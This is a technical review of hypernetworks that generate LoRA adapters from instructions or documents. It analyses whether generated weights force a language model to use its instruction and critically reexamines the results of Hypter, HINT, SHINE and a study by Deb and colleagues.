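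Charakorn and colleagues found that training a hypernetwork on outputs generalises better to new tasks than training it to copy existing LoRAs. This is probably because very different weights can produce much the same behaviour. Two LoRAs trained separately for similar tasks may have little in common numerically, so copying them doesn't teach the hypernetwork that similar descriptions should have similar effects. Training on outputs rewards any weights that produce the right outputs.

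*LoRA Adapters On Tap* mentions including a description in the prompt only for an unadapted model used for comparison. This suggests but doesn't quite establish that the adapted model received the description only through its weights.

Condensing the description into one vector can erase or shrink the differences between instructions. If two instructions have the same embedding, the hypernetwork must generate the same weights for both, even if they mean different things. If their embeddings are nearly identical, it can in principle generate different weights, but it has to learn to magnify a very small difference.

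### SHINE: using the main model to write its own adapter

Liu and colleagues regard that single vector as a severe bottleneck. Their design, published in February 2026, has no separate text encoder. The main model, Qwen3-8B, processes the text itself, and its internal states become the raw material for the LoRA:

1. Liu and colleagues add 148 learned vectors, called memory embeddings, to the end of the text. Qwen3-8B processes the whole sequence with the help of a trained LoRA of rank 128, which is active only for this step.
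2. They collect the model's hidden states at the 148 added positions in every layer. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so this gives a grid of 36 by 148 vectors.
3. A small transformer with four layers passes information around the grid.
4. They line up the 148 vectors that belong to each layer and cut them into the A and B matrices for that layer.

The number 148 comes from the size of the adapter. SHINE generates a rank-8 LoRA for every linear matrix in the main model, which takes 606,208 numbers per layer. Each hidden state has 4,096 entries, so 148 of them hold exactly that many numbers, and SHINE needs no wide output layer. The complete adapter has 21.8 million numbers, about six times as many as Text-to-LoRA's for Mistral.

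SHINE's small transformer alternates between two kinds of attention over the grid. Its odd layers compare the vectors at each memory position across all 36 depths, and its even layers compare the 148 vectors at each depth. A layer of either kind compares at most 0.8 million pairs, while full attention over all 5,328 vectors would compare about 28 million.

Attention across depths lets the generator use information from later layers when it produces the weights for an early one. A hidden state in layer 5 can't contain anything that the model computes in layer 20, so a generator that processed each layer's states separately would produce layer 5's weights without that information. Liu and colleagues compare this with backpropagation, where the update to an early layer depends on the layers above it.

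Training updates the rank-128 LoRA, the memory embeddings and the small transformer, while Qwen3-8B's original weights stay frozen. It starts with pretraining on 6 billion tokens of ordinary text. In half of this pretraining, the hypernetwork converts a passage into a LoRA, and the main model has to reproduce the passage from a fixed command. In the other half, the hypernetwork receives the passage without its last 10–30%, and the main model has to produce the whole passage, including the missing end. The command contains no information about the passage, so the main model can identify the passage only from the generated weights. HINT's pretraining was easier because the main model was always given the middle piece of the passage.

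Liu and colleagues then fine-tune the system on passages with questions and answers. The main model receives the question and any earlier turns of the conversation as text, but never the passage.

SHINE's generated weights therefore have to store a text's content, which differs from making a model follow an instruction. A LoRA that let the model recite "list three causes" perfectly would not necessarily make it list any causes. The same architecture could take an instruction in place of the passage, but the training would have to reward the model for carrying out the instruction.

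Doc-to-LoRA, Sakana AI's system for documents, uses a different training target. As chanmuzi explains, the hypernetwork learns to make the main model respond without the document as it would with the document in its prompt. Training matches the model's probabilities in these two cases for every possible next token, not only the correct one. This could in principle work for instructions too, but the generated weights would then reproduce the prompted model's behavior, including any failure to use its instruction.

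Researchers have since generated LoRAs from other kinds of text. *vSFT* (2026) lists code repositories and written skills for agents among the recent uses, and itself generates LoRAs from a supervisor's spoken-style feedback so that an agent can change its weights as it works. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* uses a hypernetwork to generate a new LoRA for each query from the query alone, without a separate instruction or task description.

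## Does generating weights from the instruction force a model to use it?

Deb and colleagues argue that it does. Ordinary training lets a model ignore its instruction, but in their design a hypernetwork also uses the instruction to generate some of the main model's weights. They describe the hypernetwork as "explicitly enforcing the use of instructions" because every output depends on those weights.

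Generating weights from the instruction doesn't force a model to use it. Every output depends on weights computed from the instruction, but those weights can be the same for every instruction, in which case the instruction has no effect.

### The constant generator

A constant generator is a hypernetwork that outputs nearly the same weights whatever the instruction says. The simplest case is a single layer, with x for the input and z for the encoded instruction. Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, write it as follows (slightly rearranged):

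y = (zᵀW + V)x + (zᵀU + b)

The first bracket is the generated weight matrix and the second is the generated bias. The instruction enters only through W and U. If training sets both to zero, the layer becomes y = Vx + b, an ordinary layer that ignores the instruction.

Larger designs can also ignore the instruction. In Deb and colleagues' equations, the weight change is zero if γ and δ are zero. Any generator that ends in a linear layer can produce the same adapter for every task if that layer's weights are zero, because the output then depends only on its biases.

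If only W is zero, the layer computes Vx + zᵀU + b. An ordinary layer does the same when z is appended to its input, which is why *MetaSDF* (2020) describes concatenation as a hypernetwork that generates only biases. Galanti and Wolf (2020), in *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks*, point out more generally that hypernetworks can do whatever a network with an embedded instruction can do, and are therefore at least as good. But this also means a hypernetwork can ignore the embedding if an ordinary network can.

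Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection*, call this problem a known failure mode of hypernetworks. Their system chooses which measurements to take for each case and generates a classifier for the measurements it has so far. They point out that the collapse can happen in the encoder, which may give different conditions the same encoding, or in the generator, which may turn different encodings into the same weights.

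MAML is a good counterexample to the forcing argument. After it adapts to a task, all its predictions use weights computed from that task's data, yet on Omniglot with fixed labels it learned to make predictions without relying on that data. Yin and colleagues explain that if the starting weights already solve every training task, the gradient is close to zero and the weights hardly move.

They also note that task information can go unused in another way, when the task-specific weights vary but the prediction doesn't depend on them. This can happen with generated weights too. A generated weight that always multiplies an activation of zero can be different for every instruction and never affect an answer.

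### What a constant generator costs

Reading the instruction can lower the expected loss by at most I(Y; I | X), and using a hypernetwork doesn't change that limit. In the earlier example, where a fraction p of inputs was ambiguous, the limit was p ln 2. If the generator produces the same weights for every instruction, the resulting increase in loss also depends on whether the main model gets the instruction as text.

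| Extra loss from a constant generator, in nats per example | p = 0 | p = 2% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model gets only the input | 0 | 0.014 | 0.35 |
| Main model also gets the instruction as text | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0, a constant generator incurs no penalty in either design. In the second row, it incurs no penalty at any p, because the main model can read the instruction directly. Deb and colleagues' system and Hypter both belong in this row. Even if their training data made the instruction essential, the generated weights would not have to encode it.

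When the main model gets only the input, gradients could move training away from a constant generator. Suppose the French review comes equally often with the sentiment question and the language question, and the model gives "positive" and "French" a probability of ½ each. After the sentiment question, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score for "positive" is ½ − 1 = −½, so training raises that score. After the language question, the gradient is +½, so training lowers it. For a single adapter shared by both tasks, the two gradients cancel. A hypernetwork can raise the score for one question and lower it for the other, provided its encoder gives the two questions different vectors. But if p = 0 and the loss has already reached zero, every gradient is zero, so training doesn't push the weights for different instructions apart.

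These results are for ideal models. A real adapter has limited capacity, so an adapter shared across hundreds of tasks may do each task slightly worse than a specialised adapter would. In that case, weights that vary with the instruction could lower the loss even when every input reveals its task. This is a reason to expect the model to use the instruction to some extent, but doesn't guarantee it.

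### What each design choice secures

**Removing the instruction from the main model's text** moves a design from the second row of the table to the first. The main model can then do better than guessing on ambiguous inputs only by using the generated weights. On inputs that reveal their task, it can still work from the input alone. HINT makes this change only partially, because its decoder can also attend to the encoded instruction.

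**Freezing the main model.** Deb and colleagues write that while the main model is frozen, their system is "forced to update the HNet parameters using the instructions as input", which lets it learn patterns specific to each instruction. All the learning does go to the hypernetwork during that time, but some of what it learns may have nothing to do with any particular instruction. Suppose the frozen model answers "n/a" too often. An adapter that made "n/a" less likely would help on many tasks, and the hypernetwork could store it in its biases. Ye and Ren report that Hypter corrected two "n/a" answers to a question about which royalty a dog breed was popular with. Either weights specific to that question or a generic adapter could have done this. Deb and colleagues also unfreeze the main model every few steps, so it can learn the tasks from the text it receives.

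**Training the hypernetwork to copy existing adapters** penalises constant output. If two tasks have target weights of 1 and −1, the best constant is 0, with a squared error of 1 on each. In general, the best constant is the average of the targets, and its mean squared error is their variance. The penalty applies even at p = 0, because the hypernetwork now has to predict a task's weights without receiving the input that would reveal the task.

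However, the hypernetwork only has to distinguish between its training tasks. Charakorn and colleagues trained one version of Text-to-LoRA to reconstruct nine existing LoRAs, and the reconstructed LoRAs performed as well as the originals. Identifying one of nine tasks takes at most ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, of information, so a single distinctive word in each description would be enough.

To prevent collapse, Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues subtract two variances from the loss, those of the encodings and the generated weights across a batch. They note that this term does not involve predictions, so it rewards a change in the weights even when the output should stay the same. Like Pan and colleagues' reward for task-specific weights, it rules out a generator that always produces the same weights, but it does not ensure that the instruction affects the answer. The term also needs several conditions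 in each batch. Deb and colleagues' batches each contain only one task, so to use it they would also have to generate weights for other instructions.

**Using the same inputs for several tasks** makes the instruction necessary under any architecture. Yin and colleagues demonstrate the effect of the data in a small experiment with sine waves, where each task is a wave of a different height and comes with a few example points. When the input was only a position along the wave, MAML and the conditional neural process both learned to use the example points. When the input also contained a label for the wave's height, which identified the task, both methods ignored the example points and failed on test tasks, where the label was random.

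However, shared inputs do not determine whether the instruction affects the output through its text or through the generated weights. If the main model has the instruction as text, it can meet the requirement by using that text, and the generated weights can stay the same for every instruction.

### The case for weight generation as a learning bias

A hypernetwork could still make it easier for a model to learn to use the instruction. In an ordinary model, the instruction competes with the input for attention, and its share may shrink as the text gets longer. A generated weight change applies in full to every token, however long the text is. Deb and colleagues also apply it to every decoder layer, so earlier layers don't have to pass the instruction on to later ones.

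Some theoretical results support this view. A network that receives x and z side by side adds their contributions within each layer, whereas generated weights multiply them. Jayakumar and colleagues prove that networks with multiplicative layers can represent everything that ordinary ReLU networks can, and some functions that those networks can only approximate. The function a ReLU network computes is made of flat pieces, so it can approximate a curved function such as the product of x and z but not match it exactly. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) proves a similar result for generated adapters.

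Multiplicative layers can also save parameters. In tests by Jayakumar and colleagues, the network size needed to learn gating or a dot product seemed to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions for ordinary networks and quadratically for multiplicative ones. Ordinary networks were better at addition, and the researchers say that multiplicative layers are not a "silver bullet".

Galanti and Wolf's theorems concern the size of the main network. Let the input have m₁ dimensions, let the instruction have m₂, and let ε be the largest permitted error. For target functions with bounded first derivatives, the results as Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues summarise them are:

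- main network of a hypernetwork: on the order of ε^(−m₁) parameters is enough
- main network that receives an embedding: at least on the order of ε^(−(m₁ + m₂)) parameters

With two dimensions each and an error of 0.1, the main network needs about 100 parameters instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The comparison doesn't limit the size of the hypernetwork, so some of the saving comes from moving parameters there from the main network. It also assumes the best possible weights, which training may not find. A pretrained language model with billions of parameters is unlikely to fail to use an instruction because its main network is too small.

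Jayakumar and colleagues' toy experiment is more relevant because it involves learning. They trained networks on many functions of one variable, some straight lines and some sine waves. The same inputs occurred in every task, so a network needed the task's identity to produce the right output. An ordinary network that received this identity as an extra input did not learn to use it. A network with a multiplicative layer did, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks. Architecture can therefore affect whether a network learns to use information it needs.

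Their larger experiment shows that generating weights can raise scores without any task information from outside, so such gains need not come from that information. On 30 levels of a 3D game, generating the agent's final layer from the level's identity improved its score. Generating that layer from the agent's own internal state, without telling it which level it was playing, improved the score by as much or more. The agent could work out the level from what it saw.

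Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues compared their hypernetwork with an ordinary network that received the same encoding as an extra input. The hypernetwork scored higher on six of nine datasets and averaged 71.3, against 70.0 for the ordinary network. This modestly supports generating weights, though the setting is far from language.

None of these comparisons tested a transformer that reads its instruction through attention, which Jayakumar and colleagues count as a multiplicative interaction in its own right. *Learning without training* (2025) shows how close the two are. Let a be the vector that an attention layer passes on for some token when there is no instruction, and a + d the vector when there is one. If W is the next weight matrix, then

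W(a + d) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / (aᵀa)

The instruction has the same effect as a rank-one change to W. Blocks with skip connections also need a change to a vector. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to newer architectures. So an ordinary prompted model already behaves as if its instruction had changed its weights. This doesn't force the model to use the instruction, because if it doesn't attend to the instruction, d and ΔW are both zero.

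ΔW varies from token to token, whereas a hypernetwork's change to the weights stays the same throughout the task. That consistency could help a model keep to its instruction. But a pretrained model can already respond to instructions given as text, while a new hypernetwork has to learn what weights to produce for them. It isn't obvious whether the consistency or the pretraining matters more, so the question needs experiments.

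### What a convincing experiment needs

A hypernetwork could score higher than an ordinary model because it has extra parameters, produces a useful generic adapter, or makes greater use of the instruction. The table shows the expected results for three hypothetical hypernetworks when the inputs are ambiguous and the main model's text doesn't include the instruction.

| Test | Constant generator | Only recognises its training tasks | Uses the instruction's meaning |
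|---|---|---|---|
| Score compared with one adapter shared by all tasks | No gain | Gain on training tasks only | Gain on training and unseen tasks |
| Swap in the instruction of another training task | Output stays the same | Output changes to match | Output changes to match |
| Swap in the instruction of an unseen task | Output stays the same | Output does not match | Output changes to match |
| Replace the instruction with random text | No change | Score falls | Score falls |

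The most important baseline is **one learned adapter shared by all tasks**, because a generator that produces the same weights for every instruction is equivalent to it. The shared adapter should have the same size, position and training data as the generated one. If it scores as well as the hypernetwork, varying the weights added nothing. Ye and Ren's baseline had no adapters. They made sure that further training would not have improved it, but their comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having an adapter from the benefit of generating a different one for each task.

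If the main model also gets the instruction as text, researchers should change the two copies separately to see which one determines the task. For example, they could generate weights from the language question and leave the sentiment question in the text. If the model answers "French", the weights determined the task. If it answers "positive", either the text or the model's habit of classifying sentiment did.

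**Random descriptions.** *ORAL* (2025), which generates LoRAs with a diffusion model, replaced the text embeddings with random ones, and accuracy fell on all six datasets. This is evidence that the generator doesn't produce the same weights for every input. But random embeddings may simply produce bad weights, and the table shows that a fall in score can't distinguish recognising a task from understanding its description. A stronger test would retrain the system with a fixed nonsense string for each task. The strings would still identify the training tasks, so any advantage of real descriptions on unseen tasks must come from their content.

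Deb and colleagues' system contains two copies of BART, so it has about twice as many weights as an ordinary BART. A fair baseline would have a similar number of trained weights, use similar training compute and be tuned as much.

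## Did the first experiments show greater use of instructions?

In both Hypter and the system by Deb and colleagues, the main model also receives the instruction as text, so a higher score does not necessarily come from weights that vary with the instruction. Neither study ran an instruction-swap test, although one of Hypter's benchmarks comes close to including one.

### Hypter's results

That benchmark is ZEST, which Weller, Lourie and colleagues designed so that a model has to read the task description (*Learning from Task Descriptions*, 2020). When they gave an 11-billion-parameter T5 the passages without the questions, it answered "n/a" every time and got an average F1 score of 1%. (F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds.) ZEST's main measure is Competence@90, the percentage of tasks on which a model's F1 is at least 90%.

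On the 599 test tasks, Hypter raised BART-Large's Competence@90 from 3.98 to 4.43, which Ye and Ren describe as an 11.3% relative improvement. The gain amounts to about three more tasks and comes from a single run of each system.

Their better evidence comes from seven runs with different random seeds, tested on the 114 development tasks. Average Competence@90 rose from 7.17 to 7.62 (p < 0.05 in a paired significance test). The improvement is probably real, but it amounts to only about half a task per run. For comparison, Weller and colleagues found that T5 could solve 7% of the development tasks at this threshold from the questions alone, without any passages.

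ZEST also includes pairs of questions that differ slightly in wording but ask for different things, such as whether visitors can hike to a waterfall and whether they can hike to a canyon. A model gets credit only if it is competent at both. This is close to a swap test, except that the two questions can come with different passages. Ye and Ren report that Hypter did better on ZEST's basic questions and on its paraphrases. They report no improvement on the pairs with different meanings, where an improvement would have been the best sign that the model relied more on its instructions.

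Hypter improved on BART-Large when trained on all 538 training tasks or on three-quarters of them, but not on fewer. Ye and Ren suggest that half the tasks may be too few because each task is like one training example for the hypernetwork.

Hypter's second benchmark shows that a hypernetwork can raise scores even when the instruction adds no information. Ye and Ren grouped questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, by a pair of words they contain, such as "when does" or "what country", and treated each pair as a task with those two words as its description. A model needs to see a question to answer it, and the question already contains the two words, so I(Y; I | X) is zero. Hypter still raised BART-Base's average F1 from 74.8 to 75.5 over seven seeds, a statistically significant gain. Adapters specialised for each type of question may have worked slightly better than one set of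 weights for all types.

In an appendix, Ye and Ren also tried giving BART-Large adapters that were the same for every task. This did not help (Competence@90 was 6.96), so adapters alone do not explain Hypter's gain. The control is imperfect because they trained the shared adapters together with BART, whereas they trained Hypter's hypernetwork in a separate stage, on top of a finished model.

### How Deb and colleagues set up their experiment

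Deb and colleagues covered a much wider range of tasks. They trained BART-Base on English tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, using either 916 tasks of all kinds or 306 that require generated text. They tested it on two sets of unseen tasks:

- **33 dissimilar tasks**, all summarisation or title writing. They removed these categories from the training data.
- **81 similar tasks**, drawn at random from the text-generation tasks. Many are close to tasks in training.

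The two sets overlap. At least five of the 33 dissimilar tasks, including one on writing titles for medical abstracts, also appear in the list of 81, which Deb and colleagues used for validation as well.

The first experiments compared standard instruction tuning, MAML, the hypernetwork, and the hypernetwork combined with MAML. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) introduced MAML, which learns good starting weights.

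Each method had four levels of instruction: a short description, a long description, one worked example, and the long description with the example. Deb and colleagues call the lowest level "None", but it still included a short description, such as "Given an article, summarize it." They therefore compare brief instructions with full ones. The full instructions also include a worked example, which can reveal the task without any description.

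Their main metric was ROUGE-2. They preferred it to ROUGE-L because models often copied the prompt into their answers early in training, which inflated ROUGE-L. All scores below are out of 100.

### How much full instructions helped

Deb and colleagues conclude that meta-learning makes instructions more effective. They report that full instructions raised scores by 250% under standard training, 549% with the hypernetwork and 1,452% with the hypernetwork and MAML. Their absolute scores on the dissimilar tasks don't show any such pattern. (The gains below are calculated before rounding.)

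| Training method | 306 training tasks: brief instructions | Full instructions | Gain | 916 training tasks: brief instructions | Full instructions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 12.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 11.1 |
| MAML | 10.8 | 12.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 13.2 | 11.6 |
| Hypernetwork | 9.6 | 12.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 9.8 |
| Hypernetwork and MAML | 9.2 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 13.7 | 9.8 |

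With 306 training tasks, both hypernetwork systems gained more from full instructions than the standard model did. With 916, they gained less.

The size of the gain is a poor measure of how much a model relies on instructions, because a large gain can mean either that the model uses full instructions well or that it does poorly with brief ones. The reversal therefore doesn't show that the hypernetwork made less use of instructions with 916 training tasks. Its gain was smaller because it started from a higher score, and it may have started higher because it made better use of the short description.

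Brief instructions gave low scores after training on 916 tasks, even though the same instructions gave scores of about 10 after training on 306. Deb and colleagues suggest that a short description becomes ambiguous when many training tasks have similar descriptions. The larger set also includes classification tasks, so the models may have responded to a vague request with a label instead of a summary. If so, part of the gain would come from learning the form of the answer, which the worked example shows directly.

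To separate the description from the example, we can compare scores with the example alone and scores with the example and the long description:

| Change in score from adding the long description to an example | Standard | MAML | Hypernetwork | Hypernetwork and MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar tasks, 306 training tasks | +0.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 | +1.5 |
| Dissimilar tasks, 916 training tasks | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
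| Similar tasks, 306 training tasks | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.9 | −1.6 |
| Similar tasks, 916 training tasks | −2.1 | −1.6 | −0.9 | −1.1 |

On the dissimilar tasks, the description helped the hypernetwork only slightly more than it helped the standard model. With 306 training tasks, MAML alone gained as much from the description as MAML with the hypernetwork did. The strongest evidence for MAML with the hypernetwork comes from the test with 916 training tasks, where it gained 0.7 points and the other methods gained almost nothing.

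On the similar tasks, the description lowered every score. Deb and colleagues say that the example is sufficient for these tasks, which would explain why adding the description didn't help, but not why it lowered the scores. Since the scores changed, the models were evidently not ignoring the description. Either they used it badly or the extra text interfered.

### Where 1,452% comes from

Deb and colleagues sorted the tasks by the standard model's score with brief instructions and divided them into hard, medium and easy groups. They then calculated the percentage improvement from full instructions for each group and averaged the three percentages:

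| Training method | Hard | Medium | Easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 642% | 78% | 29% | 250% |
| MAML | 945% | 139% | −3% | 360% |
| Hypernetwork | 1,598% | 36% | 15% | 550% |
| Hypernetwork and MAML | 4,218% | 147% | −6% | 1,453% |

The 1,452% can't be the rise in the system's average score. That average was 9.4 with brief instructions, and a 1,452% increase would bring it to about 146, above the maximum of 100.

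The hard group's 4,218% can't plausibly be a rise in the group's average either. Such a rise would have taken the average from 0.7 to 31, well above the easy group's 22. The figure is probably an average of the separate percentages for each task, which is how Deb and colleagues calculated the group figures in their task-by-task results.

Averaging percentages this way gives a lot of weight to tasks with scores near zero. Suppose a task's score rises by 4,900%, from 0.1 to 5, which is still very poor. In a group of 11 tasks, that would add 445 percentage points to the group's average and 148 to the overall figure, even if no other task improved. A task that rose from 30 to 35, a slightly larger improvement, would add 1.5 percentage points to its group's average and 0.5 to the overall figure.

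Deb and colleagues used percentages to show improvements that an ordinary average of ROUGE scores would hide. Their motive was reasonable, because scores vary so much between tasks that a few high-scoring ones can dominate the average. But a few tasks on which the model almost completely failed can dominate the percentages.

### Hard tasks and one Reddit task

Deb and colleagues also compared the training methods with one another, giving all of them full instructions. They again defined hard tasks as those on which the standard model scored lowest. With 306 training tasks, the hypernetwork improved on the standard model by an average of 67% on the hard dissimilar tasks and 8% on the medium ones, but did 2% worse on the easy ones.

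Some of this pattern would appear even if the methods were equally good, because of regression to the mean. A task can end up in the hard group partly because one training run happened to do badly on it. If Deb and colleagues had trained the standard model again with a different random seed, the second run would probably have done better than the first on the hard tasks and worse on the easy ones. They could have removed this bias by using one standard run to sort the tasks and another to compare with the hypernetwork.

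Most of the 67% comes from one task, writing titles for Reddit posts. The standard model scored 2.0 on it and the hypernetwork 13.7, an increase of 572%. The hypernetwork's average improvement on the other ten hard tasks is 17%.

In absolute terms, the same task also accounts for about four-fifths of the hypernetwork's net gain across the 33 dissimilar tasks. The average gain on the other 32 is only about 0.1 points. The hypernetwork scored higher than the standard model on 18 tasks, lower on 13 and the same on two, a split that could easily happen by chance.

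The combined system has a stronger result. It scored higher on 20 tasks and lower on 11, and its average gain is still about 0.3 points without the Reddit task.

The Reddit result may be a real effect, since both hypernetwork systems did far better on the task and MAML alone did not. But the scores can't show whether those systems correctly interpreted the request for a title when the standard model didn't, or avoided a recurring error that had little to do with the instruction. Testing the models on the same posts with an instruction for a different task would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

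The improvement also seems to depend on the training data. With 916 training tasks, the hypernetwork's average gain on hard dissimilar tasks was only 11%. If one task in that group had risen by 572%, the others would have to have fallen by about 45% on average. The combined system was more consistent, gaining 91% on the hard tasks after training on 306 tasks and 87% after training on 916.

Deb and colleagues also tested BART-Large with 916 training tasks, but they reported only percentage changes, not absolute scores, so these results have the same problems as the other percentages. On hard dissimilar tasks, the hypernetwork improved on standard training by 101% and the combined system by 81%. On easy ones, both did 7–8% worse than standard training. They suggest that the combined system may have suffered because memory limits forced them to train it in small batches.

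### What the scores support

In the study's best result, both hypernetwork systems outscored standard training on the dissimilar tasks with full instructions, whichever training set they used. The hypernetwork led by 0.4 points with 306 training tasks and 0.3 with 916, and the combined system led by 0.7 in both cases. This is modest evidence that the combined system does slightly better on unfamiliar kinds of task. Deb and colleagues report an improvement of almost 30% for the combined system, but this is again an average of percentages, and the system's average score rose by 5–6%.

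The advantage doesn't hold in every condition tested. Two test sets, two training sets and four levels of instruction give 16 comparisons between the hypernetwork and standard training. The hypernetwork scored higher in nine, lower in six and the same in one. The highest score on the similar tasks, 13.7, came from standard training with one worked example and no long description.

Deb and colleagues report no repeated runs with different seeds and no significance tests, so it is hard to say how much the scores would vary by chance. Their tuning results give some idea, since scores ranged from 12.3 to 12.8 across training schedules, a gap slightly larger than the hypernetwork's lead over standard training. With some other settings, such as a much larger hidden layer, the hypernetwork scored below the standard model's 12.4.

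Deb and colleagues also appear to have compared these settings on the test tasks. The chosen hypernetwork scores 12.82 both in their tuning results and in their main results for the dissimilar tasks. Choosing settings by their test scores tends to favour the method with more settings to tune, and they acknowledge that meta-learning models have more.

The paper reports two different scores for the standard model in the comparison most relevant to following a written description, which used 916 training tasks and only the long description. On the dissimilar tasks, the main results give the standard model 11.35, behind the hypernetwork's 11.96 and the combined system's 12.19. An appendix gives it 13.05, which would put it ahead of both. The lower score fits better with the paper's comment that the standard model did best with a description and an example together, since it scored 13.02 with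 that combination. But the paper doesn't settle which score is right. With 306 training tasks, where the main results and the appendix agree, the standard model scored higher than both hypernetwork systems when it had only the long description.

The pilot study gives the clearest reason to separate higher scores from greater use of instructions. Deb and colleagues trained early versions on about 100 tasks and tested them on validation data for summarisation and title writing:

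| System in the pilot study | Example only | Example and long description | Gain from the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.9 | 10.1 | 0.2 |
| MAML | 10.3 | 11.4 | 1.1 |
| Final hypernetwork design | 11.9 | 12.3 | 0.3 |

The hypernetwork scored about two points higher than standard training, a much larger lead than in the main experiment. But it had nearly all of that lead before it received the long description, and adding the description raised both models' scores by about the same small amount. Better use of the long description therefore did not cause the lead. The hypernetwork may have made better use of the example, which it also encodes, or benefited from its extra weights. MAML gained the most from the description in this test, even though it doesn't generate weights from it.

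The pilot also fits poorly with Ye and Ren's finding that a hypernetwork needs many training tasks, because Deb and colleagues' hypernetwork had its largest lead with the fewest tasks. The systems and data were too different for the two results to contradict each other, but together they don't clearly show how the benefit depends on the number of tasks.

### Later tests with the instruction in both places

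Neither study compared its hypernetwork with a fully matched system that used the same added weights for every task. Ivison and colleagues came closer in an experiment on P3 where a 3-billion-parameter model received the full prompt as text as well as generated weights. HINT averaged 65.4% accuracy and a retrained Hypter averaged 64.6%. A model with ordinary adapters and prefixes, the same for every task, averaged 65.5%, so generating different weights for each prompt did not improve average accuracy. These are single runs, but they agree with the small effects in the earlier studies.

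Phang (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of HyperTuning via Gisting*, tested a similar combination on Super-NaturalInstructions. His system, HyperLlama, turns a task definition and worked examples into prefixes for Llama-2-7B. In the best version, the main model also received the definition as text, and its average ROUGE score was 48.2. A fine-tuned Llama-2-7B that received both the definition and the examples as text scored 52.7. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, because HyperLlama's main model received the examples only through the prefixes. But it gives no sign that also encoding the definition in the prefixes makes up for not having the examples as text.

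## How much of an instruction gets through when weights are its only route?

HINT's main model receives the input without the instruction. The instruction reaches the decoder in two other ways, in encoded form and through the generated weights. Ivison and colleagues tested the model with each of these removed in turn. With only the generated weights, it kept a little over half of the benefit of having the instruction as text.

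### HINT with one route closed

Ivison and colleagues tested T5 models with 3 billion parameters on 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. The instruction was the task definition, without worked examples.

| How the instruction reached the main model | ROUGE-L | Share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 12.4 | 0% |
| Generated weights only | 32.1 | 54% |
| Encoded instruction only, through the decoder | 40.9 | 78% |
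| Both (the full HINT) | 47.2 | 95% |
| As text, in front of every input | 48.9 | 100% |

The last column divides each system's gain over the no-instruction baseline by the gain from having the instruction as text. For generated weights alone, this is

(32.1 − 12.4) / (48.9 − 12.4) = 19.7 / 36.5 ≈ 54%

A generator that produced the same weights for every instruction could not have produced this gain. It would be equivalent to adding one shared set of adapters to a model that never receives the instruction, and shared adapters help little here. When Ivison and colleagues added them to the model that gets the instruction as text, its score rose by only 0.9 points. The generated weights must therefore have differed between tasks in a useful way, even for tasks not seen in training.

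However, the 54% is a share of the gain in ROUGE-L, not of the instruction's content. Half of the correct outputs in this collection are a single token, so a hypernetwork could raise the score considerably by passing on little more than the permitted labels. In Yin and colleagues' tests, label information accounted for nearly ten points of the score of a model this size.

The two routes also overlap. The generated weights alone add 19.7 points to the no-instruction score and the encoded instruction alone adds 28.5, but together they add only 34.8. The weights therefore add 6.3 points once the decoder has the encoded instruction. About half of that gain depends on HINT's extra pretraining, since HINT scored 44.0 without it. These are single runs, and the paper gives both 47.2 and 46.3 for what seems to be the same system, so a difference of one point means little.

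### Why some generated weights carried nothing

HINT normally generates adapters and prefixes together. Without the encoded instruction, adapters alone scored 30.1 and prefixes of the usual length scored 12.1. Generated LoRAs scored 12.1 at rank 128 and 12.6 at rank 512, no better than the model that got no instruction.

An earlier system had already shown that an instruction can pass through a LoRA. In *HyperTuning*, Phang, Mao and colleagues (2022) trained a hypernetwork called HyperT5 to generate either prefixes or LoRAs for a frozen T5. On Super-NaturalInstructions, the main model received only the input. The 3-billion-parameter HyperT5, given only the task definition, scored 38.9 with either prefixes or LoRAs, against 46.6 for a T5 fine-tuned with the definition as text. If the no-instruction score of 12.4 from HINT's experiments applies here too, HyperT5's weights recovered about 77%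 of the benefit, so HINT's 54% is not a limit on what weights can carry.

The difference probably lies in training. HINT's hypernetwork shares its encoder with the main model, so the same weights have to serve two purposes. HyperT5's hypernetwork has its own encoder and was pretrained on web text for ten times as many steps. For that pretraining, Phang and colleagues cut each passage into four pieces. The hypernetwork gets the first and fourth, and the main model gets the second and has to predict the third. They kept the second piece to 32 tokens so that the main model would have to depend on the generated weights. Like the data-based remedy from the meta-learning work, this makes the input a poor guide to the output.

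Without this pretraining, HyperT5 did about as badly on P3 as a single adapter shared by all tasks. A generator that produced the same weights for every instruction would get that score, but we can't tell from the score alone whether HyperT5 did this.

Hypter, which has no such pretraining, performed similarly when Ivison and colleagues rebuilt it at the same size. It scored 16.8 with the instruction removed from the main model's input. When its hypernetwork also received two worked examples, the score fell to 14.2, whereas the full HINT gained six points from them. Ye and Ren's original Hypter could also rely on the instruction text.

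Phang and colleagues suggest that generated weights still perform worse than instructions given as text partly because a hypernetwork has to produce its weights before any input arrives. When the instruction and input are in the same text, the model can refer back to the instruction as it processes each input. If an instruction includes a rule for unanswerable questions, for instance, the weights must already contain that rule in a usable form, even if only one input in fifty needs it.

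### A smaller gap on P3

Ivison and colleagues measured accuracy on nine unseen P3 tasks. The model scored 57.5% with no prompt, 60.3% when only HINT's hypernetwork received the prompt, and 64.4% with the prompt as text. The text prompt added only 6.9 points, and HINT recovered 2.8 of them, or 41%. Hypter scored 56.2%, slightly worse than no prompt.

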